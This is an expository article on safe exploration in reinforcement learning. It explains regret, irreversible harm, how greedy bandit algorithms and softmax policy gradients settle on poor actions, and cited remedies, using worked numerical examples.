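# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning and the risk of settling on local optima

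## What is exploration, and what does it cost?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by acting and receiving numerical rewards for the results. The agent is not shown the right answers, so it has to try actions to find out which ones bring reward. Exploration means trying an action that does not currently look best in order to learn from the result. The agent gives up reward while it explores, and in some settings its exploration damages equipment or hurts people. An agent that avoids these drawbacks by exploring too little may settle on behavior much worse than it could have found.

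### A robot with two routes

A small invented example introduces the standard terms, which Murphy (2024) sets out at length in *Reinforcement Learning*. A robot carries parcels from a loading bay to an office. At every moment it is in some state (its location and whether it is upright) and takes an action, such as turning into the corridor or driving across the yard. Each action leads to a new state and a reward, which is 1 for handing over the parcel and 0 for everything else. One run is an episode, which ends when the robot delivers the parcel or tips over on a ramp in the yard. The robot's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. A policy can be random, for instance "take the corridor nine times in ten". If the chances of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there, the setup is a Markov decision process (MDP).

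Rewards that come sooner usually count for more. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of waiting:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The value of a state under a policy is the average return the agent gets from that state if it follows the policy. With γ = 0.9, the loading bay has value 0.9² = 0.81 under the policy "always take the corridor", because the corridor never fails and its reward arrives on the third move. The yard needs only two moves, but with probability p the robot tips over on the ramp and earns nothing, so the value is 0.9 × (1 − p). The two values are equal at p = 0.1, so the yard is the better route if the robot tips over less than one time in ten.

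The robot could calculate the answer if it knew p, but it does not, and it can learn p only by driving across the yard.

### Why the agent sees so little

Most of the theory starts from a simpler version of this problem, the bandit, which has only one state. Every morning the robot picks a route, receives a reward (the return of that run) and faces the same choice the next morning. The options are called "arms" because the problem is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".

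The bandit problem is hard because the agent observes only the outcome of the arm it chose. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor who sees how a patient responds to the prescribed treatment but never how the same patient would have responded to a different one. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the learner therefore cannot directly assess the quality of an action it does not play. The agent's choices determine what data it learns from, whereas in most of machine learning the data set exists before learning starts.

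So each choice earns a reward now and provides information for later choices. Taking the option with the best record so far is called exploitation. When the agent already understands that option well, earning reward conflicts with gaining information, because exploitation earns the most reward but provides the least information. If the robot could see each morning how both routes would have gone, there would be no conflict, since it could take the better-looking route every time and still learn about the other one.

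### Regret

The usual measure of how well an agent handles this conflict is regret, the reward it loses over time compared with always making the best choice. Write μ(a) for the average reward of arm a, μ* for the highest of these averages, and a_t for the arm the agent picks in round t. After T rounds the regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(\mu^{*} - \mathbb{E}[\mu(a_t)]\bigr)$$

where 𝔼 averages over any randomness in the agent's choices. Suppose the ramp in fact tips the robot 5% of the time. The yard is then worth 0.855 a run and the corridor 0.81, and a robot that never leaves the corridor loses 0.045 every morning: 45 after a thousand runs, 450 after ten thousand. That is linear regret, and an agent with linear regret never stops losing. The aim is regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

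Regret also includes the reward lost while exploring. If the ramp were worse and tipped the robot 20% of the time, each run through the yard would be worth only 0.72, which is 0.09 less than the better route, so 25 trial runs would add 25 × 0.09 = 2.25 to the regret. If the yard is the better route, the robot gains the same amount by switching to it for 50 runs.

Some regret is unavoidable. Foster and Rakhlin show that any algorithm choosing among A arms over T rounds has regret at least of the order of √(AT) on some problem. For two arms, that is about 141 at ten thousand rounds and 1,414 at a million, up to a constant factor, so the regret per round falls tenfold. The bound grows this quickly with the number of arms because the learner sees only the outcome of the arm it chose. When it sees every arm's outcome in every round, the achievable regret grows only with the logarithm of the number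 of arms.

### Forgone reward and harm

The regret formula measures everything in reward, so it treats reward lost on a bad morning as interchangeable with reward that a better policy earns later. This is reasonable when a robot arrives late, but it works poorly when the robot lies broken at the bottom of a ramp and can't earn the reward back.

The calculation above counted a tip-over as one lost parcel, which assumes that somebody sets the robot back on its wheels before the next run. If nobody does, a 5% chance of tipping on each run means the robot completes 19 crossings on average before it tips over for good. Its total reward is then about 17 units, compared with 810 for a thousand runs through the corridor. Even with a risk of one in a thousand per run, the yard is the worse choice over a thousand runs (about 570 against 810). The bandit cannot represent this permanent loss, because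 every round starts afresh whatever happened in the last one.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) based their definition of safety on the agent's ability to return to states it has left. They observed that most exploration methods with proven guarantees assume the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy can take the agent from any state to any other, or informally that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The guarantees no longer hold when this assumption is false, as it is for a helicopter that can crash, yet papers tended to present it as a harmless technicality.

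The robot can also harm other people. If it knocks over a passer-by and still delivers on time, it gets its full reward. A designer could subtract reward for every collision, but then enough fast deliveries would make up for one, which may not be what anyone wants. Much of the research on safety therefore records harm in a separate signal, called the cost, and limits it instead of trading it against reward.

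Exploration methods that achieve low regret can still be dangerous. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, give two common examples: ε-greedy, which takes a random action a small fraction of the time, and R-max, which treats whatever the agent has not yet explored as if it were excellent. Neither is designed to avoid danger. In a video game the worst outcome is a lost score, but a cleaning robot experimenting with mopping could put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The researchers add that more sophisticated exploration could do more damage than random exploration, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan gets into more trouble than one that acts randomly. They are fairly hopeful, though, because a little prior knowledge often helps a lot. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying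 a book is safer than buying a tiger.

### How the problem got its name

The phrase "safe exploration" dates back to at least 2008, when Hans and colleagues used it in the title of a conference paper. Moldovan and Abbeel later objected that this work judged safety from the best estimate of how the environment behaves and ignored how uncertain that estimate was. They instead restrict the agent to policies under which it could still return to its starting point, with at least a chosen probability, whenever someone stops the experiment. They proved that deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently on every problem. Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that it can check.

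Four years later, Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration among five practical problems in preventing accidents with AI systems, along with side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight and robustness to changed conditions. They classed it as a failure that can occur even when the designer has specified the right objective, because the agent does not yet know enough to avoid doing damage. They considered it arguably already the most studied of the five. Hard-coded rules were often enough, such as one that overrides a helicopter's policy and makes it climb when it is near the ground, but this works only when there are few ways to fail and the designers know them all in advance.

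*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration broadly, as minimising the harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process. Its main case is self-driving cars, whose makers use data from vehicles on public roads to improve their software. In the two accidents it examines, the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the probable cause more to inadequate safety measures around the system than to the technical failure itself, so an algorithm with a safety guarantee would have fixed only part of the problem.

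### Reading the two ends of a confidence interval

Methods for exploring, and methods for exploring safely, mostly run on the same piece of statistics. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, computed so that it contains the true value with at least some chosen probability. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a number of trials n fixed in advance, a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a range of

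$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

around the observed average, where δ is the chance of missing the true value that one is willing to accept. At δ = 0.05 this comes to ±0.27 after 25 trials and ±0.05 after 700. Halving the width takes four times the data.

An agent that uses its results to decide what to try next has not fixed n in advance, and it needs all its intervals to hold at once. Foster and Rakhlin therefore use a wider range, ±√(2 ln(2AT²/δ)/n), which is more than four times as wide for two arms and a thousand rounds. At that width, 25 trials of a route would rule out nothing. The simpler formula is enough to show the idea.

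Say the robot has made 700 runs through the corridor, averaging 0.81, and 25 through the yard, averaging 0.79. Three of the yard runs ended in a tip-over. The corridor has the higher average, but its interval runs from 0.76 to 0.86, while the yard's runs from 0.52 to 1 (the formula gives 1.06, but the maximum is 1). An optimistic robot acts as if each uncertain option were as good as the data allow, so it compares the upper ends, 0.86 and 1, and takes the yard. A pessimistic robot acts as if each option were as bad as the data allow, so it compares the lower ends, 0.76 and 0.52, and stays in the corridor. For harm, the pessimistic estimate is the upper end of the interval. Three tip-overs in 25 runs is a rate of 12%, but the data allow a rate as high as 39%.

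The optimistic robot collects data about the yard, so if its estimate was too high, the interval shrinks and the estimate is corrected. The pessimistic robot collects no data there, so its interval for the yard stays as wide as it was.

Nothing stops an agent from being optimistic about reward and pessimistic about danger, and the algorithm of Moldovan and Abbeel is an early case. It adds a bonus for visiting poorly known territory, which is a form of optimism, and checks each plan against a lower bound on the probability of getting home. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a patch of Mars of 2 km by 1 km, using real terrain data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so a crater was easy to enter and impossible to leave. They scored each run by how much it reduced the uncertainty (measured as entropy) in the rover's map of the terrain:

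| Required probability of being able to return | Reduction in map uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| no requirement | 3,214 |

Stricter safety requirements reduced exploration, but the rover with no safety requirement learned least because it quickly got stuck in a crater. A rover with a 98% safety requirement did just as badly when its safety calculation used average predictions and ignored uncertainty. These results come from one simulated landscape, so the exact ratios mean little, but they show that caution can increase the total amount an agent learns when mistakes are permanent.

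### Local optima

Pessimism has its own way of going wrong, which is to keep the robot in the corridor for good. A local optimum, in the broad sense that matters here, is a policy at which a learning method stays, or nearly stays, although a better policy exists. At least three different things can hold it there:

- The agent never collects the data that would correct a wrong estimate, as when a greedy robot, which always takes the route with the better average, gives up on the yard after three unlucky tip-overs.
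- The learning signal for the better action is too weak, as when a method adjusts the policy a little after each outcome and the policy hardly ever takes the action in question.
- The agent cannot reach the better policy through steps it knows to be safe.

The algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from a few points known to be safe and moves outward, trying only state-action pairs already known to satisfy the safety constraint. However long it runs, it cannot reach a better route if getting there means crossing states that it cannot certify as safe.

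These situations can look identical to an observer, who sees the robot take the corridor every morning, but they call for different remedies. A few dozen more runs through the yard might well correct an unlucky estimate, but they won't help a robot whose safety rule forbids the ramp.

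## Why does always taking the best-looking action get stuck?

A greedy agent can give up on its best action after a few unlucky results, as the robot did with the yard, and sometimes after just one.

### One unlucky trial

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. The agent tries each arm once and from then on pulls the one with the higher average reward. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A gives 0 and B gives 1 on these first tries, so the agent pulls B next. B's average then stays above 0 no matter how often it gives 0, because its first reward was 1. The agent therefore never pulls A again, and A's average stays at 0.

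Each pull of B yields 0.1 less reward on average than a pull of A, so expected regret grows by at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a round. The true figure is higher because the agent can end up on B in other ways. For instance, both first trials yield no reward with probability 0.2. If the agent breaks ties with a fair coin, it then picks arms at random until one yields a reward, and keeps pulling that arm forever. That arm is B with probability 5/11, which raises the lower bound to about 0.029 a round.

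Hardly any single run looks like this average. In at least 29% of runs, the agent ends up losing 0.1 every round forever, and in most of the others it soon stops losing anything. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example in which the arms differ more, with reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The greedy algorithm fails to find the better arm with probability at least 0.01, and with probability 0.81 it always chooses the better arm after the first two pulls.

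A longer trial period reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. After five trials of each arm in the opening example, there is still a 1% chance that A has given no reward and B has given at least one. That chance is above zero for any fixed number of trials, so regret still grows linearly, but more slowly.

### Decoys

In this example, pulling B reveals nothing about A, but in many real problems, trying one action gives information about others. A shop that has sold at two prices, for instance, has learned something about the prices in between. Such knowledge might bring a greedy agent back to the best action without deliberate exploration. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when this happens in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*.

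In this setup, a reward function f gives the average reward of each arm. The agent knows a class of possible reward functions that contains the true one, f*. Each round, the agent finds the function in the class that best fits its data by least squares, then pulls the arm with the highest average reward under that function.

A decoy is another function in the class, f_dec, whose best arm a_dec is not really the best, but which gives the correct average for that arm:

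$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}}) = f^{*}(a_{\text{dec}}) < f^{*}(a^{*})$$

where a* is the truly best arm. In the opening example the truth is (0.6, 0.5), and (0.4, 0.5) is a decoy. B pays 0.5 under both, so an agent that pulls only B never gets data that could tell them apart.

A problem is self-identifiable if, for every inferior arm, learning that arm's exact average is enough to show that the arm is inferior. This is true exactly when the problem has no decoy. For example, suppose the agent knew in advance that the two averages add up to 1.1. Once it learned that B's average is 0.5, it could work out that A's average is 0.6 without pulling A.

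Let K be the number of arms, T₀ the number of warm-up rounds before the agent turns greedy, and Γ(f) the smallest non-zero difference, on any arm, between f and another function in the class. For finite classes, Slivkins and colleagues prove two things:

- If f* has no decoy, greedy's expected regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ(f*))² · O(log t), whatever the warm-up data.
- If f* has a decoy and the warm-up consists of one trial of each arm, then with some probability p > 0 the agent pulls the decoy arm in every later round. Its expected regret is at least (t − T₀) · p · (f*(a*) − f*(a_dec)), which is linear.

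The proof for problems without decoys shows that the agent pulls each inferior arm only a limited number of times. Suppose the agent has pulled one such arm about K/Γ² times, up to logarithmic factors. The arm's average reward is then very close to its true mean. Any function that gives this arm a different mean is wrong by at least Γ on all of those pulls, so it fits the data worse than f* does, and least squares does not select it. The selected function therefore gives the arm its true mean. Since there is no decoy, every such function gives some other arm a higher mean, so the agent pulls a different arm.

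A decoy traps the agent when two events happen together. The single warm-up trial of every other arm has to land within Γ(f_dec)/2 of the value the decoy predicts for it, and the running average on the decoy arm has to stay within Γ(f_dec)/2 of its true mean forever. The decoy then fits the data best in every round, so the agent keeps pulling the decoy arm and collects no more data on the other arms that could overturn the fit. The two events are independent because they concern different arms, and each has a positive probability, so there is a positive probability that both happen.

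The theorem separates regret that grows linearly from regret that doesn't, but it is a poor guide to how fast linear regret grows. It guarantees a probability of getting stuck of at least e^(−O(K/Γ²)). With two arms and Γ = 0.1, K/Γ² is 200, so this lower bound is close to zero, although the true probability in the opening example is at least 29%. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that the constants may be extreme in both directions.

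They also found that the greedy algorithm avoids linear regret only on problems where almost any sensible algorithm would. On a self-identifiable problem, an algorithm has sublinear regret as long as it stops pulling an arm once the data show, with high confidence, exactly what the arm's average reward is and that the arm is inferior. This is a very weak requirement, because pulling such an arm would bring neither information nor the best available reward. It is sufficient because, on these problems, pulling any inferior arm enough times reveals that it is inferior.

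### Which problems have decoys

Slivkins and colleagues checked several standard problem classes, after rounding the parameters to a grid to make each class finite. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information, called the context, before each choice, as a doctor sees a patient's age and test results.

| Problem class | What the agent knows in advance | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms with a known sum | The two averages add up to a given number | Succeeds |
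| Linear bandit (two or more dimensions) | Reward is a weighted sum of the arm's features | Fails on almost all instances |
| Lipschitz bandit | Similar arms have similar rewards | Fails on almost all instances |
| Polynomial bandit | Reward is a polynomial in a single number, such as a price | Fails on almost all instances |
| Linear contextual bandit, diverse contexts | Reward is a weighted sum of features that vary by round | Succeeds |
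| Linear contextual bandit, contexts with little variety | The same | Can fail |
| Lipschitz contextual bandit | Similar contexts and arms have similar rewards | Fails on almost all instances |

Decoys arise easily in the polynomial case. Suppose a shop's profit at price a is 0.8 − (a − 0.6)², and the shop knows the curvature of this hill but not where its top is. At a price of 0.2 the profit is 0.64, so a hill of the same shape with its top at 0.2 and a height of 0.64 is a decoy. A shop that settles there earns 0.16 less per round than it would at the best price. There is another decoy at 0.5, where the loss is only 0.01 per round. Even if an agent knows the exact shape of the curve, it can't find the top by taking all its measurements at one point.

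The same dividing line holds for episodic reinforcement learning with a finite class of models, if the agent always follows the best policy of the model with the highest likelihood. Here, a decoy is a model that correctly predicts everything the agent will observe under an inferior policy, but in which that policy is the best one. For the parcel robot, a model in which the ramp tips it over 20% of the time is a decoy when the true rate is 5%, because both rates predict the same mornings in the corridor.

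*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) extends the result to people who learn from one another's choices, modelling them as a greedy algorithm. It cites the 2025 characterisation, in which such an algorithm typically has a positive probability of failure on bandits with K arms. For example, if each customer buys the product with the best reviews so far, a good product with an unlucky first review may never get a second one.

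### When the data come for free

People keep returning to greedy methods because exploration has practical drawbacks. It burdens today's users for the benefit of later ones, it takes engineering work, and a platform can't force its customers to try unpopular products. And in some problems, a greedy agent gets the data it needs as a by-product of earning reward.

#### Varied contexts

Suppose a doctor always chooses whichever of two treatments looks better for the patient, and each treatment's effect depends linearly on the patient's features. If the patients vary enough, each treatment looks better for some of them, so the doctor keeps using and learning about both. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) developed this argument and observed that such greedy policies are attractive where exploration would be costly or unethical.

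The argument works because its conditions rule out decoys. In the linear model, one vector of unknown weights determines all rewards. Slivkins and colleagues show that if each arm's possible feature vectors span the whole space and vary independently across arms, the average rewards of any policy give enough equations to solve for every weight, so no decoy can exist. Even a small random perturbation of the contexts is enough to rule decoys out, but the known regret bound is of order √T/σ for noise of size σ, so it doubles when the noise halves.

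The argument breaks down if one arm's reward depends on a weight that affects no other arm. A new drug that works by an unrelated mechanism might be an example. If early data make that weight look bad, the doctor stops prescribing the drug, and data from patients on other treatments can't correct the estimate, however varied those patients are. Jedor and colleagues doubt that contexts are diverse enough in many practical settings.

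*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) provides the best-known experimental support for the greedy method in contextual bandits. It turned more than 500 supervised-learning data sets into contextual bandits, using each example's features as the context and its possible labels as the actions. The algorithm learned only how good its own choice was. An optimistic method called RegCB did best overall. Plain greedy came a close second and often beat methods that explore deliberately. On some data sets, RegCB and greedy both explored too little, and a more cautious method won.

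*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* cites the comparison as strong empirical validation of its theory. That seems fair for data like this, where the examples vary and don't depend on the algorithm's actions, but the comparison is weak evidence about problems with few or nearly identical contexts.

Bietti and colleagues also point out a drawback of greedy policies that regret doesn't measure. Companies often want to use old logs to estimate how a new policy would have done. A standard way is to divide each observed loss by the old policy's probability of choosing that action, so that rare choices count for more. A greedy policy chooses one action with certainty, so its logs can't be used this way to evaluate the actions it passed over.

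#### Many good arms

In the opening example, greedy fails because the only good arm happens to give low rewards early on. If there are hundreds of arms and dozens are nearly optimal, all of those dozens would have to give low early rewards for greedy to fail this way. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems with k arms and T rounds, where k is at least √T and the arms' average rewards are drawn at random from a distribution such as the uniform one.

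With so many arms, even a well-designed exploring method is wasteful. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods, which pull the arm whose confidence interval reaches highest, first have to try all k arms, which adds regret of order k. No method can do better than order √T here. For rewards of 0 or 1, greedy's regret is at most of order max(k, T/k), leaving out logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, this bound is 1,000 with ten arms, 100 with a hundred arms and 1,000 again with a thousand. An agent facing a thousand arms can therefore run greedy on a hundred chosen at random and get the best achievable order.

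The proven bound is weaker for more general rewards. But in simulations with normally distributed noise, the greedy method on a random subset of arms still beat every other method that Bayati and colleagues tried, including exploring methods that were also restricted to subsets of arms.

Jedor and colleagues dropped the assumption that the averages come from a known distribution. They prove that for any ε > 0

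$$R_T \le T e^{-N_\varepsilon \varepsilon^2/2} + 3\varepsilon T + \frac{6K}{\varepsilon} + \sum_k \Delta_k$$

where N_ε is the number of arms within ε of the best and Δ_k is the amount by which arm k falls short of it. The first term covers the chance that all the near-optimal arms disappoint. The next is the price of settling for a near-optimal arm, and the last two are the cost of trying and discarding the rest. With two fixed arms the bound is useless, because N_ε is at most 2 and the first two terms can't both be small. It becomes useful when there are many good arms.

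This doesn't contradict the theorem about decoys. The agent may still get stuck forever, but on an arm almost as good as the best one.

#### Randomness from outside

The strongest recent claim for greedy learning concerns problems where all the uncertainty comes from outside. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, use inventory as an example. A shop with x items in stock orders a more, customers ask for ξ, and max(x + a − ξ, 0) are left. The shop knows this rule and its own costs and prices, but not the pattern of demand, which its orders don't affect. Once it has seen the day's demand, it can calculate what any other order would have earned.

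So the agent gets feedback on every action and no longer has to give up reward to learn. Liang and colleagues study a greedy planner, which estimates the pattern of demand from past data and then acts as if the estimate were correct. They prove that its regret over K episodes of H steps is of order H²|Ξ|√K, up to logarithmic factors, where |Ξ| is the number of possible demand levels. The bound doesn't depend on the number of stock levels or possible orders. In their simulations, the greedy planner also did better than optimistic versions of the same planner.

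They present this as overturning the conventional wisdom that exploration is necessary, but the conditions are strict. They also prove that if either the reward rule or the rule for the next state is unknown, every purely exploiting algorithm has linear regret on some problem. The shop would break the assumptions just by recording sales instead of demand. It then couldn't tell how many customers left empty-handed on a sold-out day, so the size of its order would again determine what it could learn.

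### Imaginary successes

A small change to the greedy rule goes a long way towards preventing the failure in the opening example. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, analyse a rule for rewards of 0 or 1 that gives each arm the score

$$\frac{S + \alpha}{N + \beta}$$

where N is the number of times the agent has pulled the arm and S is the number of successes. The agent pulls the arm with the highest score. In effect it adds α imaginary successes and β imaginary trials to every arm's record, and with α = β = 0 the rule is plain greedy.

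With α = β = 2 and the unlucky start, in which A paid 0 and B paid 1, A's score is (0 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 0.67 and B's is (1 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 1, so the agent pulls B. As the agent keeps pulling B, the imaginary pulls matter less and B's score drifts towards its true average of 0.5. Eventually it falls below 0.67, and the agent goes back to A. This can happen quickly, since two failures in a row take B's score from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.6.

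The rule is greedy, but it still explores because its scores are optimistic for arms with little data. All the imaginary trials here are successes, so such an arm scores above its observed success rate. With α = 1 and β = 2, half of the imaginary trials are failures. A's score is then 0.33, B's settles around 0.5, and the agent may never return to A. Zhou and colleagues therefore require α/β to be at least as high as the best arm's true average.

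The agent can still get stuck with α = β = 2. If A fails twice more after the agent returns to it, A's score drops to 0.4, and B's score may stay above that forever. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the regret over T rounds into two parts. The first is the loss from settling on a worse arm, which grows linearly with T. To calculate it, they multiply each worse arm's loss per round by the probability of settling on that arm, add up the results, and multiply the total by T. The second is a one-off loss from giving the worse arms extra trials before dropping them. As α and β increase, the first part shrinks exponentially, while the second grows only in proportion to them.

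For two arms with averages p₁ > p₂, their approximate upper bound simplifies to

$$R(T) \lesssim \frac{T(p_1-p_2)}{2}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\Delta(p_1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right) + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \alpha - p_1\beta$$

In the opening example, if α and β both equal s, this becomes 0.05 · T · e^(−s/3) + 0.4 · s.

### Why the horizon matters

The best s depends on how long the agent will run. Suppose an exploring agent pulls B 100 extra times to be sure of its choice, and loses 10 by doing so. This can't be worthwhile in a 50-round experiment, where even an agent that pulled B every time would lose only 5. Plain greedy loses at least 0.029 a round, so it has lost 10 after about 350 rounds at the latest. From then on, the exploring agent is ahead if its trials showed which action is better.

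The formula makes the same trade-off precise. It is minimised at s = 3 ln(T/24):

| Rounds | Best s | Probability of settling on B | Regret by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 or fewer | 0 (plain greedy) | – | – |
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 1.2% | 5.7 |
| 100,000 | 25.0 | 0.012% | 11.2 |

The formula is an approximation for large s, so the exact cut-off at 24 rounds means little. It does show that an agent with a deadline should accept some risk of settling on the wrong arm, and less risk the further away the deadline is. An agent tuned for 1,000 rounds and left running for 100,000 would lose about 124, because regret is still linear for fixed α and β. Most theory ranks methods as T goes to infinity, where any linear term eventually dominates. That ranking can be wrong for a clinical trial or a product launch of fixed length.

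This calculation uses the true averages, which a real agent doesn't know. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested versions that estimate the averages along the way and reset α and β from time to time. They ran them against thirteen standard methods on randomly generated problems with two or five arms. For five arms with averages drawn uniformly, the mean regret was as follows (the exploring methods in the middle rows belong to the section on directed exploration):

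| Method | 3,000 rounds | 8,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain greedy | 132 | 347 |
| ε-greedy, random 10% of the time | 113 | 275 |
| UCB1 | 114 | 168 |
| Thompson sampling | 24.1 | 30.1 |
| Optimistic Gittins indices | 19.3 | 26.0 |
| Regularised greedy, horizon unknown | 18.0 | 25.0 |
| Regularised greedy, horizon known | 17.2 | 23.3 |

Plain greedy's regret grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of rounds, as the theory predicts. The regularised version that knows the horizon had the lowest regret of all the usable methods in each of the 24 settings, on average 13.5% below the best competitor. It also needed a small fraction of the computing time. The regret of the version that doesn't know the horizon was 10.2% below the best competitor's.

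These results come from simulations by the method's designers, with at most five arms and rewards of 0 or 1, and the advantage was smaller with five arms than with two. The gap between plain and regularised greedy is much larger than the gap between regularised greedy and the best exploring methods, so the results support a little early optimism more strongly than they support doing without exploration.

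## Why can gradient-based learning settle on a poor policy?

A greedy agent gets stuck because it stops trying an action altogether. An agent trained with a policy gradient method can get stuck even though it keeps a positive probability for every action. It adjusts these probabilities a little after each outcome, and the probability of the best action can become so small that the agent hardly learns about it. The agent can still return to that action, but it may first spend thousands of steps, or vastly more, on a worse one.

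### The push on each action

Take a bandit in which action a pays r(a). The usual way to turn a list of numbers into probabilities is the softmax. Each action has a parameter θ(a), and the policy takes it with probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(b)}}$$

The average reward is J = Σ π(b) r(b). A policy gradient method climbs J by changing each parameter in proportion to its effect on J. Raising θ(a) makes a more likely and everything else less likely:

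$$\frac{\partial \pi(b)}{\partial \theta(a)} = \pi(b)\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[b=a] - \pi(a)\bigr)$$

where 𝟏[b=a] is 1 for action a itself and 0 for the others. Multiplying by r(b) and adding up over all b gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(a)} = \pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a) - J\bigr)$$

For a softmax policy, each gradient step adds η π(a)(r(a) − J) to θ(a), the action's preference parameter. Here η is the learning rate, π(a) is the probability of taking the action, and r(a) − J is the action's advantage, meaning its expected reward minus the policy's average reward. Because the update is proportional to π(a), the parameter for a rarely taken action changes only slightly, even if the action's advantage is large.

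Suppose three actions pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy has nearly settled on the second, so that J = 0.893:

| Action | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 0.107 | 0.0011 |
| Second-best | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.007 | 0.0069 |
| Worst | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.793 | −0.0079 |

The second-best action gains about six times as fast as the best one, and the probability of the best action falls. The calculation is correct, and J still rises. The quickest way to raise J from here is to stop taking the worst action, and most of the probability this frees goes to the action that already has the most.

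The worst action causes the trouble by pulling the average below 0.9, which makes the second-best action look better than average. Without it, at probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, the pushes would be +0.001 on the best action and −0.001 on the other. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the condition for the best action to gain fastest near such a corner: the ratio of its probability to the worst action's must be at least

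$$\frac{r(2)-r(3)}{2\,(r(1)-r(2))}$$

Here that is 4, and the policy starts at 1. If the second-best action paid 0.99, the ratio would have to be about 45.

With exact gradients and η = 1, the best action's probability drops from 1% to about 0.6% over roughly the first 400 steps, and takes more than 1,800 steps in total to match the second-best action's. For most of that time, almost nothing changes. Even with the worst action gone, a best action with small probability p needs roughly 5/p steps to catch up, which is 5,000 steps at p = 0.001 and 5 million at p = 0.000001.

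A policy can get stuck on a suboptimal action even if it rarely chose that action at first. Mei and Osband started a policy with a 1% probability of choosing the best action, 5% for the second-best and 94% for the worst. The second-best action was more likely than the best and its reward was almost as high, so the policy shifted to it first and needed over 7,000 iterations to move away from it. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) gives a construction in which the plateau, the period when the policy barely improves, grows in proportion to the number of actions.

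### Faster methods and sampled rewards

These calculations used the rewards of all three actions, which a bandit agent never sees together. It can estimate them by dividing the reward it received by the probability of the action it took and counting every other reward as zero, which is right on average. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, asked what this substitution does to three methods:

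- Softmax policy gradient is the method described so far.
- Natural policy gradient corrects for the way parameters map to probabilities. In a bandit it adds η · r(a) to every θ(a), so rare actions no longer get weaker pushes. It is the prototype for TRPO and PPO, two widely used training methods.
- Normalised policy gradient divides the gradient by its own length, so that steps don't shrink on a plateau.

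| Method | Exact gradients | Sampled gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Shortfall shrinks like 1/t | Reaches the best action |
| Natural | Shortfall shrinks exponentially | Can settle on any action |
| Normalised | Shortfall shrinks exponentially | Can settle on any action |

In the example, natural policy gradient with exact gradients escapes the trap in 46 steps because the best action gains 0.1 on the second-best at every step.

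With sampled gradients, an agent might choose between only the two better actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, starting from equal probabilities with η = 1. If it takes the worse action first, the update adds 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 to that action's parameter, raising its probability to 86%. Taking it a second time raises the probability to 95%, and a third time to 98%. Multiplying the probabilities over all steps, starting with the initial 50%, gives a 39% chance that the agent always takes the worse action.

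Mei and colleagues measure this tendency by the committal rate. Imagine that the agent takes action a at every step from the start, and watch how fast the probability of doing anything else shrinks:

$$\kappa(a) = \sup\Bigl\{\alpha \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\, t^{\alpha}\,[1-\pi_t(a)] < \infty\Bigr\}$$

A method with κ = 1 shrinks it roughly like 1/t. If it shrinks exponentially, κ is infinite.

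The threshold is κ = 1 because the chance of taking a forever is the product of all the π_t(a). If the probability of leaving is 1/(t+1) at step t, the product over T steps is ½ · ⅔ · ¾ · … = 1/(T+1), which goes to zero, so the agent is certain to try something else. If it is 1/2^t, the agent has a chance of about 0.29 of taking a forever. Mei and colleagues prove that a method can be guaranteed to reach the best action only if κ is at most 1 for every inferior action. Softmax policy gradient has κ = 1, while the other two have infinite κ. A low κ isn't enough by itself, since a method that never updates has κ = 0 and learns nothing.

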